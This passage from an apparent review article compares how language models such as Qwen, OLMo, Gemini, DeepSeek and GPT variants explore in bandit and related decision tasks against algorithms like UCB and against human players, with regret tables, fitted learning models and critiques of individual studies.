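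The main results come from an easy version of the problem, in which each arm always returned exactly its mean reward and the prompt contained a summarized history. Regret is scaled from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst). A player that picks one arm at random and never switches scores 0.5 on average. One that tries each arm once and then stays with the best loses 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500, or 0.15. UCB1, the original version of UCB, scored exactly that, and the greedy rule would do the same. The test therefore shows little more than whether a model tries every arm once.

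The table gives the regret with helpful names, then with misleading names.

| Model | Names | Bandit | Farm | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Neutral | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| | Sentiment | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.34 |
| | Rank | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.90 |
| | World knowledge | – | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Neutral | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
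| | Sentiment | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
| | Rank | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| | World knowledge | – | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Neutral | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| | Sentiment | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| | Rank | 0.13 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| | World knowledge | – | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| UCB1 | Any | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

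With neutral names, Qwen and Gemini tried all three arms in every run and matched UCB1 almost exactly. When the names were ranks, Qwen relied on them and largely stopped exploring. In the explicit bandit problem with helpful names, it chose the arm called "Highest Reward" in all ten rounds of every run and had zero regret. With misleading names, it tried only 1.7 arms per run on average and did very poorly, with a regret of 0.79.

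OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, tried an average of fewer than 1.5 arms per run in the farm and clothing games, even when the names were neutral. Its regret of 0.47 is about what a player gets by picking an arm at random and staying with it. Meaningful names determined which arm OLMo settled on, but it would have settled on one anyway. With misleading rank names in the clothing game, it chose the worst arm in all 100 rounds of its ten runs.

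The rank names are an extreme case because a name like "Highest Reward" is a statement about the payoffs, and in the misleading version it is false. A player that has tried only this arm and received 25 has no evidence against the name. Staying with the arm shows too much trust in the prompt, but not necessarily that the model ignored its data. The sentiment names don't state anything about the payoffs, and with them Qwen's regret rose only to about 0.3.

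Most of the names did not mislead Gemini, but the misleading clothing did. Austin and colleagues print its reasoning from one game with a user in a cold climate. By the seventh turn, it had received 25 for a flannel shirt and 50 for a midweight T-shirt, and had never tried the tank top, which paid 75. It dismissed the tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold and returned to the flannel, reasoning that a warm shirt should do better than it had so far. Here the model did have evidence against its expectations. It wrote about balancing exploration and exploitation throughout, but chose which arms to explore based on the weather.

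The differences between the models are hard to interpret because Austin and colleagues limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning but set no limit for Gemini. Qwen's good result with neutral names also depended on the summary. When the prompt gave the raw history instead, Qwen tried only about two of the three arms, and its regret was 0.23 in the bandit problem and 0.38 on the farm. This may be because the summary lists an untried arm with a count of zero, whereas the raw history omits it.

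Adding noise made little difference. Qwen's regret with misleading rank names in the bandit problem was 0.87 at the highest noise level. Even that level was mild, with a standard deviation of 12.5 and neighboring arms 25 apart. In the five-button problem, the gap is only about 0.4 standard deviations, so telling two arms apart takes roughly 24 times as many tries. Ten runs are enough to establish a difference as large as that between 0.00 and 0.79, but small differences in the table may be due to chance.

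### Rewards below zero

Austin and colleagues also changed the rewards to −25, −50 and −75. This kept the gaps between rewards the same, so an algorithm that tries every arm once and then compares averages plays exactly as before, but the models explored much more. With misleading rank names, regret fell from 0.71–0.90 to 0.15–0.20 for Qwen and from 0.79–1.00 to 0.28–0.42 for OLMo. OLMo also improved with neutral names, from 0.47 to 0.14 on the farm. Gemini's regret with misleading clothing names fell from 0.56 to 0.27.

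To find where the change occurs, the researchers had a program make the first choice. It chose the arm with the most attractive name, returned a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model switched arms on its next turn. They varied the reward in steps of 0.1 and ran each setting 20 times. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was below zero. Gemini showed the effect only in the clothing game with world-knowledge names. The size of the reward had no clear effect in this test.

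Austin and colleagues attribute the result to conventions in the models' training data, where a negative reward usually means that something has gone wrong. A simpler explanation is that the player assumes an untried arm gives a reward of about zero and always picks the arm it currently values most. Such a player would stay after a reward of 25 and leave after −25. Many ordinary learning algorithms start their estimates at zero and behave this way, so sensitivity to the sign is not unique to language models.

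Evidence also suggests that models judge rewards by comparison. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes and Yax (2024) found that a learning rule that values each outcome relative to others nearby describes models' choices well in several bandit tasks. After the first choice in a new game, the model has no other outcome to compare with, which may be why zero matters so much at that point.

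### Warnings and instructions to explore

Two additions to the prompt were meant to counter the influence of the arm names. The first was a warning that names might be misleading and need not match the rewards. The second was the same warning with "Make sure to explore" added. The table shows regret in the cases where the names or the lack of exploration hurt performance most, and in one case with helpful names.

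| Model, names and game | No addition | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misleading rank, bandit | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, misleading rank, clothing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| OLMo, misleading rank, clothing | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| OLMo, misleading world knowledge, clothing | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Gemini, misleading world knowledge, clothing | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
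| OLMo, neutral, clothing | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Qwen, helpful rank, bandit | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The warning alone was enough for Gemini, which explored well in most other games, but it did little for OLMo, whose main problem was that it did not explore at all. The instruction worked for all three models, but the game suits it unusually well. Because one try reveals an arm's value, a model can follow the instruction by trying each arm once, without judging how much exploration is enough. On the noisy five-button problem, a hint to explore was not enough by itself for GPT-4 to succeed. As the last row shows, the instruction also wastes tries when the names are right, because the model checks arms it had no need to check.

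### Two planets and a habit of staying

Wang, Ward and Zhang studied arm order and sampling settings in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. The model plays a space explorer who visits Planet X or Planet Y in each of 100 rounds and finds either gold or nothing. In one game, both planets yield gold with probability 0.25. In the other, X yields gold with probability 0.75 and Y with probability 0.25. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 each played 200 runs per condition, far more than in most studies of this kind.

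The researchers varied temperature together with top-p, a setting that restricts each draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The four combinations were temperature 0 with top-p 0.5, temperature 1 with top-p 0.5, temperature 1 with top-p 1, and temperature 2 with top-p 1. The first two are almost the same because the reply was a single token, X or Y, and a top-p of 0.5 removes one letter if the other has more than half of the probability. Only the last two leave real randomness in the choice.

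In the first round, the models almost always chose X. They then tended to keep choosing the same planet. The study calls a run stubborn if at least 80 per cent of its choices went to one planet. When the planets were equally rewarding and the temperature was 0, 97 per cent of DeepSeek's runs were stubborn, as were 95 per cent of Gemini's and 90 per cent of GPT-4.1's. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3 per cent of the time, or roughly twice per run, since about 75 of the 100 visits found nothing.

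The study concludes that models turn a small effect of position into a stubborn preference. The stubbornness is clear, but position had a much weaker effect on which arm the models ended up favouring. Gemini chose X 61 per cent of the time at temperature 0, which is a real tilt because the margin of error with 200 runs is about six points. GPT-4.1's tilt of three to five points and DeepSeek's tilt of about three points towards Y are within that margin. A model that starts on X but often gets no reward there has many chances to switch, and many runs ended up mostly on Y.

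The design also cannot show that position caused the first choice, because X came first in the prompt in every run. A preference for the first option would look the same as a preference for the letter X, and "Planet X" is already a familiar phrase. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of a two-player guessing game, shows how to separate the two effects. It uses twelve versions of the prompt, combining three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both listing orders. Each letter therefore appears equally often in each position and on each action.

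In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took a related precaution in a gambling task with four decks of cards, two of them good. They varied which two decks were good, covering all six possible pairs. A habit of choosing deck A therefore helps in half of the arrangements and hurts in the other half, although it still affects every run.

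Studies of one-off choices suggest that position matters most when the model has little reason to prefer either option. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), position bias was concentrated where the two options were close in value. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, it was largest when the instructions told the model to choose each action half of the time. At the start of a bandit game, the model also has little reason to prefer either arm, because it knows nothing about them. Position should matter less once the rewards show that one arm is clearly better.

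*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reversed the order of the planets that served as arms and tried other pairs of letters as their names, using DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. The learning curves were similar in every version, and the models moved to the better planet. The main experiment used the letters E and V because results with that pair depended less on the order.

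### What staying costs

When the planets are equally likely to yield gold, staying on one of them does not lower the expected reward. Any sequence of choices finds gold about 25 times in 100 rounds, and the models' averages at temperature 0 ranged from 24.6 to 25.4. The study describes flexible exploration as essential in this game, but exploring more could not have raised the expected reward. The models did not have this information, however, and the same habit would find less gold if the unvisited planet were better. A game with equal planets cannot measure how much less.

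With unequal planets, always choosing X finds gold 75 times on average. At temperature 0, Gemini averaged 74.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 73.2. DeepSeek averaged 72.7 at temperature 1 with top-p 0.5. The study describes the models as falling short of an oracle, a player that knows the better arm from the start, but every learner falls short of that. By the UCB formula given earlier, UCB would visit the worse planet about nine times and average about 70.5, below all three results.

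The game favored the models, however, because the better planet was always X, where they nearly always began. A more informative version would swap the planets' odds, making Y the better one. A model that started on X would then find gold only a quarter of the time until it first tried Y, as in the equal game. Any run of the equal game in which a model never tried Y therefore shows how a model could fail completely in the swapped game. The published data from individual runs would show how many such runs there were.

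Even with this advantage, DeepSeek seems to have stayed on the worse planet, Y, throughout a few runs. At temperature 0 it chose the better planet, X, in 95 per cent of rounds, with a margin of error of three points. If every run had included about five visits to Y, the margin would be only a fraction of a point. A margin of three points would result if DeepSeek stayed on X throughout 95 per cent of runs and on Y throughout the other 5 per cent. This is an inference from the averages, but it also fits how rarely DeepSeek switched. In the runs spent on Y, it would have found gold about 25 times instead of 75, which can't be seen from the overall average of 73.

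The reversal experiment measures more directly how much staying with one planet hurts performance, because the better planet changes during the game. A planet gives a reward with probability 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and the probabilities change after the model has mostly chosen the target planet for several rounds, or after 16 rounds if it hasn't. Over 250 rounds, choosing by coin toss would win 125 times on average. When the changes followed a fixed cycle, DeepSeek-V3.2 won only 84 times, GPT-5.2 120 times and Gemini 3 Flash 126 times. DeepSeek switched after only about 4 per cent of its losses and kept choosing the formerly better planet for about 20 rounds after a change. This schedule is hard on slow learners, because the probabilities may be about to change again by the time they adapt. Still, the same habit that did almost no harm in the fixed game left DeepSeek well below chance.

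The first study limited replies to one token, and the second told the models to answer with a single letter, so neither shows what the models would do if they could write out the counts and think about them. A long list of visits to X may also encourage a model to continue the pattern with little regard for the rewards.

### Turning up the temperature

The first study concludes that sampling settings change the models' surface behavior but not their underlying strategy. Gemini is a clear exception. At temperature 2, it chose the better planet 65 per cent of the time, down from 98, and found gold 50 times per run, down from 74. The study attributes the fall to invalid replies, which made up about 2 per cent of the total and counted as finding nothing.

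That cannot be the main reason. Two invalid replies in 100 rounds lose at most 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 finds. The change in choices matters far more, since visiting the better planet 65 times and the worse one 35 times gives

$$65 \times 0.75 + 35 \times 0.25 = 57.5$$

finds on average. Most of the drop from 74 to 50 therefore comes from choosing the worse planet more often. Invalid replies might bring the average down to 56, which still leaves about six finds unexplained. For invalid replies to account for all of the difference between 57.5 and 50, they would have to make up at least 10 per cent of the total, so one of the reported figures may be wrong.

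The conclusion holds up better for other models. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) used the same prompt at low, default and high temperatures and found no systematic change in how models explored. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests one-off choices between travel bookings, raised the temperature to 0.7 for five models that always chose by position. Four continued to do so. The fifth began to vary its answers, but these still had little to do with price.

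Randomness helps more when there are too many options to try one by one. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) asked models to sort texts into as many as 150 categories, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback. One of their two successful methods kept only the model's correct answers in the prompt and worked best at temperature 2. Their program allowed only valid category names, so a high temperature could not produce unreadable replies. Gurjar and colleagues test another, more controlled way of adding randomness.

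### A learning model fitted to the choices

To explain the stubbornness, the first planet study fitted a Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard description of learning from psychology. It keeps a value $V(a)$ for each planet, starting at zero. After a visit to planet $a$ with reward $r$, the value moves part of the way towards that reward:

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + A\,\bigl(r_t - V_t(a)\bigr).$$

The learning rate $A$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.1, a first find raises a planet's value from 0 to 0.1, and a single disappointment later on lowers it only slightly. The probability of choosing Y is then

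$$P(Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau\,(V(Y) - V(X))}}.$$

The inverse temperature $\tau$ describes how strictly choices follow the values. It is estimated from the choices and is separate from the temperature setting. When $\tau$ is 0, both planets are equally likely to be chosen, and when it is very high, the planet with the higher value is always chosen.

The fitted learning rates were low, from 0.09 to 0.22 with equal planets and from 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones. The inverse temperature was almost exactly 5 in nearly every case. The study interprets these values as a single strategy of slow learning and near-deterministic choice. Early luck gives one planet a slight lead, the model chooses the leading planet every time, and later losses are too weak to reverse the lead.

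But 5 was also the highest value the researchers allowed, and it is too low to produce the behavior when the planets are equal. If a find counts as 1 and a failure as 0, as the study's totals imply, a planet that yields a find a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25. Against an unvisited planet valued at 0, the formula gives a probability of staying of $1/(1+e^{-1.25})$, or about 78 per cent. The fitted player would therefore leave roughly one round in five, while DeepSeek and Gemini left after only 3 per cent of their failures. Either the limit was too tight or the equation lacks something, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of the result. The researchers reject the idea that the limit distorted their results, but they list a mis-specified model as a possibility for future work.

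In the reversal study, the estimated inverse temperature depends heavily on the equation fitted to the choices. Wang and colleagues fitted a second version in which a win on one planet also lowers the value of the other. When changes were unpredictable, this reduced the inverse temperature from 7.5 to 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 7.0 to 3.8 for GPT-5.2. They warn against treating a high inverse temperature as a direct measure of stubbornness. The switch counts show that the models rarely switched planets, but the reason remains unknown.

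### When a name is worth trusting

The three-arm game of Austin and colleagues makes it possible to calculate how reliable a name must be before it is worth following without checking. Trying all three arms costs 75 in total, however long the game lasts. Following a name that points to the worst arm costs 50 in every round. If names are wrong in this way with probability $p$ and the game has $T$ rounds, blind trust pays only when

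$$50\,p\,T < 75, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{1.5}{T}.$$

In a ten-round game, the arm names must be right at least 85 per cent of the time for trusting them to be better than testing the arms. In a 100-round game, they must be right 98.5 per cent of the time, because a wrong choice loses more reward with every extra round and the reward lost to testing stays the same. Prior knowledge is most valuable in short games, or when there are too many arms to try them all.

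The sorting task of Monea and colleagues is of the second kind. A model can infer from a name such as "calendar update" which requests belong to a category before it sees any feedback. With meaningful names, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from 6 to 72 per cent accuracy at sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. With strings such as "label5" in place of the names, models still learned, but reached lower accuracies. On a task with 150 categories, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1 to 28 per cent. It made no progress without the rewards, so it was learning from the feedback.

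Relevant knowledge can also fail to help when the prompt presents the problem in an unfamiliar form. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) gave a bandit algorithm a language model's predictions as extra data. The predictions helped with news recommendations, where the model could read the headlines and the user's past choices, but not with mushrooms described by codes for features such as cap shape and odor. The model could associate a foul smell with danger but could not reliably turn that into the task's rewards of 5 and −35.

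A good score on a task with meaningful arm names may reflect the model's prior knowledge, learning from the rewards, or both. Repeating the task with random strings as names, and again with the original names swapped between arms, would show how much each contributes.

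## Comparisons of language models with human players

The studies so far mostly compare language models with algorithms, but a model that performs worse than UCB may still do as well as the person it would advise or replace. To test this, several research groups have given people and models the same tasks. Some also fit the same equation to the choices of both, to separate three tendencies that a total score combines: choosing at random some of the time (random exploration), choosing an arm because its value is uncertain (directed exploration), and repeating the last choice.

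*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, a 2025 preprint since published in the *INFORMS Journal on Data Science*, is the most detailed comparison. It uses two tasks from psychology, one with fixed payoffs and one with drifting payoffs.

### One equation for people and models

The equation needs two numbers for each arm $k$: an estimate $Q_k$ of its mean reward, and the uncertainty $S_k$ of that estimate, expressed as a standard deviation. The researchers compute both from the rewards the player has seen, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy readings. After a reward $r$ from arm $k$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the filter makes the changes

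$$\kappa = \frac{S_k^2}{S_k^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad Q_k \leftarrow Q_k + \kappa\,(r - Q_k), \qquad S_k^2 \leftarrow (1-\kappa)\,S_k^2.$$

The estimate moves towards the reward, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model, but the steps get smaller as the uncertainty falls. The probability that the player chooses arm $k$ in round $t$ is then

$$P(a_t = k) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\,[\,Q_k + \varphi S_k + \rho\, I_k\,]\}}{\sum_j \exp\{\beta\,[\,Q_j + \varphi S_j + \rho\, I_j\,]\}},$$

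where $I_k$ is 1 if the player chose arm $k$ in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The three parameters have these usual interpretations:

- $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choices follow the scores in square brackets. A low value means more random exploration.
- $\varphi$ is a bonus for uncertainty, similar to the bonus in UCB. A positive value means directed exploration.
- $\rho$ is a bonus for the arm chosen last. A positive value means that the player tends to repeat choices.

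Suppose machine 1 gives 8 points on the first try in a new game with two slot machines. The filter starts both machines at an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 10, and this result changes machine 1's estimate to 7.3 and its uncertainty to 3.0. With the average values fitted to people, the probability of trying machine 2 next is 41 per cent, but it would be only 3 per cent without the uncertainty bonus. The probability is 12 per cent with the values fitted to GPT-4o-mini and over 99 per cent with those fitted to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

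### Two machines and ten rounds

In the first task, each machine has a fixed mean payout, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The human data come from an earlier online study in which 45 people played 20 games each for a fixed fee of $1.50. Each version of each model played 300 games. The prompt included the sentence "You are a real human agent" and listed every past choice and payout. The researchers asked the ordinary models either to answer without explanation or to write out their reasoning first. For two models with built-in reasoning, they raised or lowered the amount of reasoning instead.

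In each pair of figures below, the first is for the version with less or no reasoning, and the second is for the version with more.

| Player | $\beta$ | $\varphi$ | $\rho$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 / 0.29 | −0.26 / 0.11 | 0.59 / −0.10 | 13.5 / 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 / 0.30 | −0.11 / 1.67 | 1.10 / 1.94 | 11.0 / 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 / 0.32 | −0.22 / 2.55 | 0.52 / 2.02 | 10.9 / 16.6 |
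| o3-mini | 0.38 / 0.42 | 1.20 / 2.56 | 3.91 / 4.64 | 11.9 / 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 1.10 | 2.41 / 0.24 | 19.7 / 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 4.72 | 14.0 |
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 11.3 |
| UCB | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 14.7 |

Reasoning raised both $\beta$ and $\varphi$ in all five pairs, so the models chose less randomly and favored uncertain machines more. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost exactly matched people on both parameters.

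Its regret was higher than theirs, however, at 15.7 compared with 11.3. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning did about as well as people, with a regret of 10.9, although its $\varphi$ had the opposite sign. Reasoning increased regret for three of the five models by two to six points, with all standard errors below one point. A model that chooses more like a person therefore doesn't necessarily have lower regret.

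The short game probably explains why. The average gap between the two machines is

$$10\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 11.3,$$

so a player who tries each machine once and then always plays the better one loses 11.3 points on average. That leaves little room for improvement, and every further check of the worse machine adds to the loss with few rounds left in which to benefit. When the researchers extended the game to 300 rounds, the models with more advanced reasoning had about the same regret as UCB.

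### Four machines with drifting payoffs

The second task lasts 300 rounds. Four machines start with means of 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. Each mean then changes at random while drifting back towards 50, so a player has to keep checking machines that used to be poor. The human players were 31 men, mostly university students, who had taken a placebo in a drug study and earned a bonus based on their points. Each version of each model played 15 runs. Regret here is the gap between each payout and the highest that any machine would have given in that round, so it partly reflects bad luck.

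| Player | $\beta$ | $\varphi$ | $\rho$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 / 0.04 | −8.0 / −10.5 | 6.6 / 2.4 | 3,599 / 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.08 / 0.10 | −6.1 / −2.8 | 10.9 / 0.7 | 3,686 / 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 / 0.09 | −4.4 / −3.5 | −0.5 / 0.8 | 3,089 / 1,678 |
| o3-mini | 0.07 / 0.10 | −6.6 / −4.2 | 12.1 / −3.7 | 3,064 / 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 / 0.11 | −4.2 / −2.9 | 4.6 / −2.1 | 2,551 / 1,551 |
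| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.14 | −2.5 | −2.0 | 1,532 |
| People | 0.17 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 1,509 |
| UCB | 0.06 | −10.0 | −2.5 | 2,308 |

Reasoning reduced regret in all five model pairs, in one case by more than half. Without reasoning, every model did worse than UCB and much worse than people. Several models that used reasoning did about as well as people, although the standard errors are large (125 points for people and about 170 to 250 for the best models).

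People also adapted more steadily than the models. The share of rounds in which they chose the machine with the highest estimated mean stayed fairly stable. The models' share fluctuated widely and typically peaked around round 50, as it did for UCB, which assumes fixed payoffs. The researchers conclude that the models committed to a machine too early and adjusted only after much evidence that the payoffs had changed.

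The models had the advantage of a complete written record of past payouts, while people had to keep track of them from a screen that showed four colored squares. But the models were told only that the machines "provide uncertain rewards over time", which does not make clear that the average rewards change. The models may have committed early partly because they reasonably took the averages to be fixed.

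### Random or just repetitive?

The researchers interpret the models' low values of $\beta$ in the drifting task as a sign that they explore more randomly than people do. But the models' choices were very predictable. Zhang's *Online Appendix for “Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans”* reports how well three versions of the equation predict choices that were not used to fit them. The table converts the scores for three of the players into the typical probability that each version assigned to the player's actual choice. Pure guessing would give 25 per cent.

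| Player | $\beta$ only | With $\varphi$ | With $\varphi$ and $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no reasoning | 36% | 94% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| People | 52% | 53% | 54% |

The equation predicts GPT-4o-mini's next choice with 94 per cent probability, so the model was hardly choosing at random. It probably kept repeating its choices, and $\varphi$ captured this, leaving nothing for $\rho$ to explain. In this task, the machine played last always has the lowest uncertainty. On the study's assumptions about drift, uncertainty is about 2.2 points for a machine in constant use and about 9.3 for one that the player has long ignored. With a $\varphi$ of −8, an ignored machine has a handicap of about 56 points, so the model will almost never return to it. Under the human value of 0.9, the same machine gets a bonus of 6 points. On this reading, the low $\beta$ means that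 GPT-4o-mini's choices depended little on the estimated payoffs, which agrees with its tendency to repeat choices in the two-planet games.

UCB has the most negative $\varphi$ among the players in the earlier table except for one version of GPT-4o-mini, even though its whole design is to favor uncertain arms. The researchers acknowledge that their equation does not describe how algorithms or language models work, and they treat the parameters as a summary of behavior. Their own tests show how misleading the summary can be. They fitted the equation to known algorithms in the two-machine task with fixed payoffs and 300 rounds:

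- The greedy rule, which never explores on purpose, had a $\varphi$ of 3.3. This may be because the researchers made every algorithm try each machine once at the start.
- Epsilon-greedy with nine random choices in ten had a $\varphi$ of 27, although its exploration ignores uncertainty entirely.
- As Zhang reports, making UCB's bonus almost three times as large lowered $\varphi$ from 1.8 to 0.9 and $\beta$ from 0.84 to 0.36. More directed exploration therefore looked like more randomness.

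Conclusions about how a language model explores can also change with the equation used. The researchers fitted a second equation, in which exploration comes only from random noise that shrinks as an arm is tried more often. By that measure o3-mini explored too little, while its $\varphi$ in the ten-round task suggests more directed exploration than in people. Conclusions from the learning model fitted to the planet games in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* could likewise change with a different equation.

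The regret figures are the firmer result because they do not depend on any of these equations. The fits do show one other clear difference, which is that people vary more than runs of the same model. In the drifting task, the standard deviation of $\varphi$ was 0.85 between people, but no more than about 0.3 between runs of any model. Repeated runs of a single model are therefore a poor substitute for a group of people, even if the average of those runs is right.

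### When models beat people

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They had 120 people and five models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) play the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but lose money in the long run because of occasional penalties, while the other two pay less per card but produce a net gain.

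All five models chose the good decks significantly more often than people did, and all but GPT-4o came close to UCB and epsilon-greedy. In the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about equally between the two good decks, while each model preferred one of them. Both decks have the same expected return, so this preference did not lower the models' expected winnings. In a task with drifting payoffs, however, it could leave a model with outdated information about the other deck.

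Li and colleagues also fitted a learning model and found higher learning rates in language models than in people. They interpret a higher rate as a stronger reliance on the accumulated past. In the planet study, the rate is the weight of the latest reward, so the low rates found there do not contradict this result.

Their result seems to conflict with the finding that models adapt less well than people, because most of the models also beat people at a card-sorting test that requires adapting to changing conditions. The kind of change may matter. When a sorting rule changes, a player immediately starts to make mistakes, but a player can't notice that an ignored machine's payoff has drifted until they try that machine again.

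Another concern is that the models' training data may include descriptions of published psychological tests and of how people play them. Li and colleagues reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs for this reason. The two slot-machine tasks date from 2018 and 2006, and the human data for the first are publicly available. Exposure to the literature could suggest a good strategy or help a model imitate human choices, especially when the prompt describes it as human, but it would not reveal which machine is better in a new game.

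### Separating the search for evidence from its use

In an ordinary bandit, a player can do poorly by gathering too little evidence or by using it badly. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with a game in which gathering evidence earns nothing. One of four buttons lights up red 90 per cent of the time, and the other three do so 50 per cent of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then must name the biased button. Up to three buttons may be unavailable in each round.

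The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one. At the start, each has a probability of 25 per cent. If button A shows red, its probability rises to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 3\times 0.5} = 37.5\%,$$

and the player should press it again. If it shows green, its probability falls to about 6 per cent and the player should move on. Following this strategy and naming the most probable button at the end succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games.

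Forty-six people played 100 games each in a live competition, and each version of each model played at least 1,400. The researchers tested eight reasoning models at low and high effort, along with other models that wrote a short chain of thought or answered with a single token. People succeeded in about 61 per cent of games, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

To locate the errors, the researchers calculated how often each player would have succeeded if it had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence it gathered. The difference between 67.8 per cent and this rate is the player's sampling loss, and the further drop to its actual success rate is its inference loss.

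| Player | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning models at high effort, average | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People gathered evidence almost perfectly but sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from it, while the reasoning models' errors came mainly from how they gathered evidence. High reasoning effort reduced the models' inference loss (from wrong conclusions) by 10.9 points on average, but their sampling loss (from poor evidence gathering) by only 3.0. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, significantly so in all but one case. Too little reasoning does not seem to explain this, because gpt-oss-20b, an open model, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing a button to press and only 2,000 to 5,000 when naming its final answer.

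These results partly agree with those from the drifting machines. In both studies, reasoning brought the best models to about human level overall, but a weakness in gathering information remained. The button game requires a different skill, however, because the most useful press is usually on the leading candidate, so a player who strongly prefers uncertain options would do badly. The button study used only one set of probabilities and one number of buttons, and Guiomar and colleagues note that other settings might change the effect of reasoning.

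Guiomar and colleagues also fitted an equation to the choices, with parameters for memory, how strictly the final answer follows the evidence, and the habit of repeating a press. High effort moved most models towards the human values, although their errors still came mainly from a different part of the task than human errors did. The researchers then examined the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b to look for a mechanism. In one game, the evidence switched from favoring button C to favoring button A around round 11. At high effort, the activity moved from a pattern typical of choosing C to one typical of choosing A, while at low effort it stayed near C throughout, as the fitted equation had predicted. The activity provides evidence beyond the choices themselves, but this is a correlation in one example, and the researchers did not alter the activity to see whether the choice would change.

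### An open-ended search

Players can also explore without a fixed list of arms. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used the game Little Alchemy 2, in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them into new elements. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, so trying pairs at random soon stops working. A good player looks for elements that can be used in many further combinations. "Human", for example, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one.

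People found 42 elements on average, GPT-4o found 35 and the reasoning model o1 found 177. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level. The models without built-in reasoning mostly chose elements they had used little, while people also considered what an element might lead to. Higher temperatures made these models try more new pairs, but most of them failed. A more detailed prompt, with advice on strategy and a reminder to avoid repeats, did not significantly improve GPT-4o's result.

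In the open model Llama 3.1 70B, information about how little an element had been used appeared in the early layers of the network, near the information about the choice, while information about an element's future usefulness appeared much later. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model settles on a choice too early (hence "too fast" in the title), but they say the underlying cause remains unclear. Players have posted lists of working combinations on the web, so part of o1's lead over people could come from remembering recipes rather than exploring well.

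## Experiments that separate the causes of failure

In the search for the biased button, reasoning models used evidence well but gathered it poorly. An ordinary bandit game requires both skills, so a bad run can have several causes. The model may misread its data and fail to identify which arm is ahead. It may identify that arm correctly but settle on it before trying the others enough. Or it may reason correctly that it should try another arm, then not choose that arm. These faults need different remedies, and a few experiments isolate them.

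### Naming the best arm from a finished record

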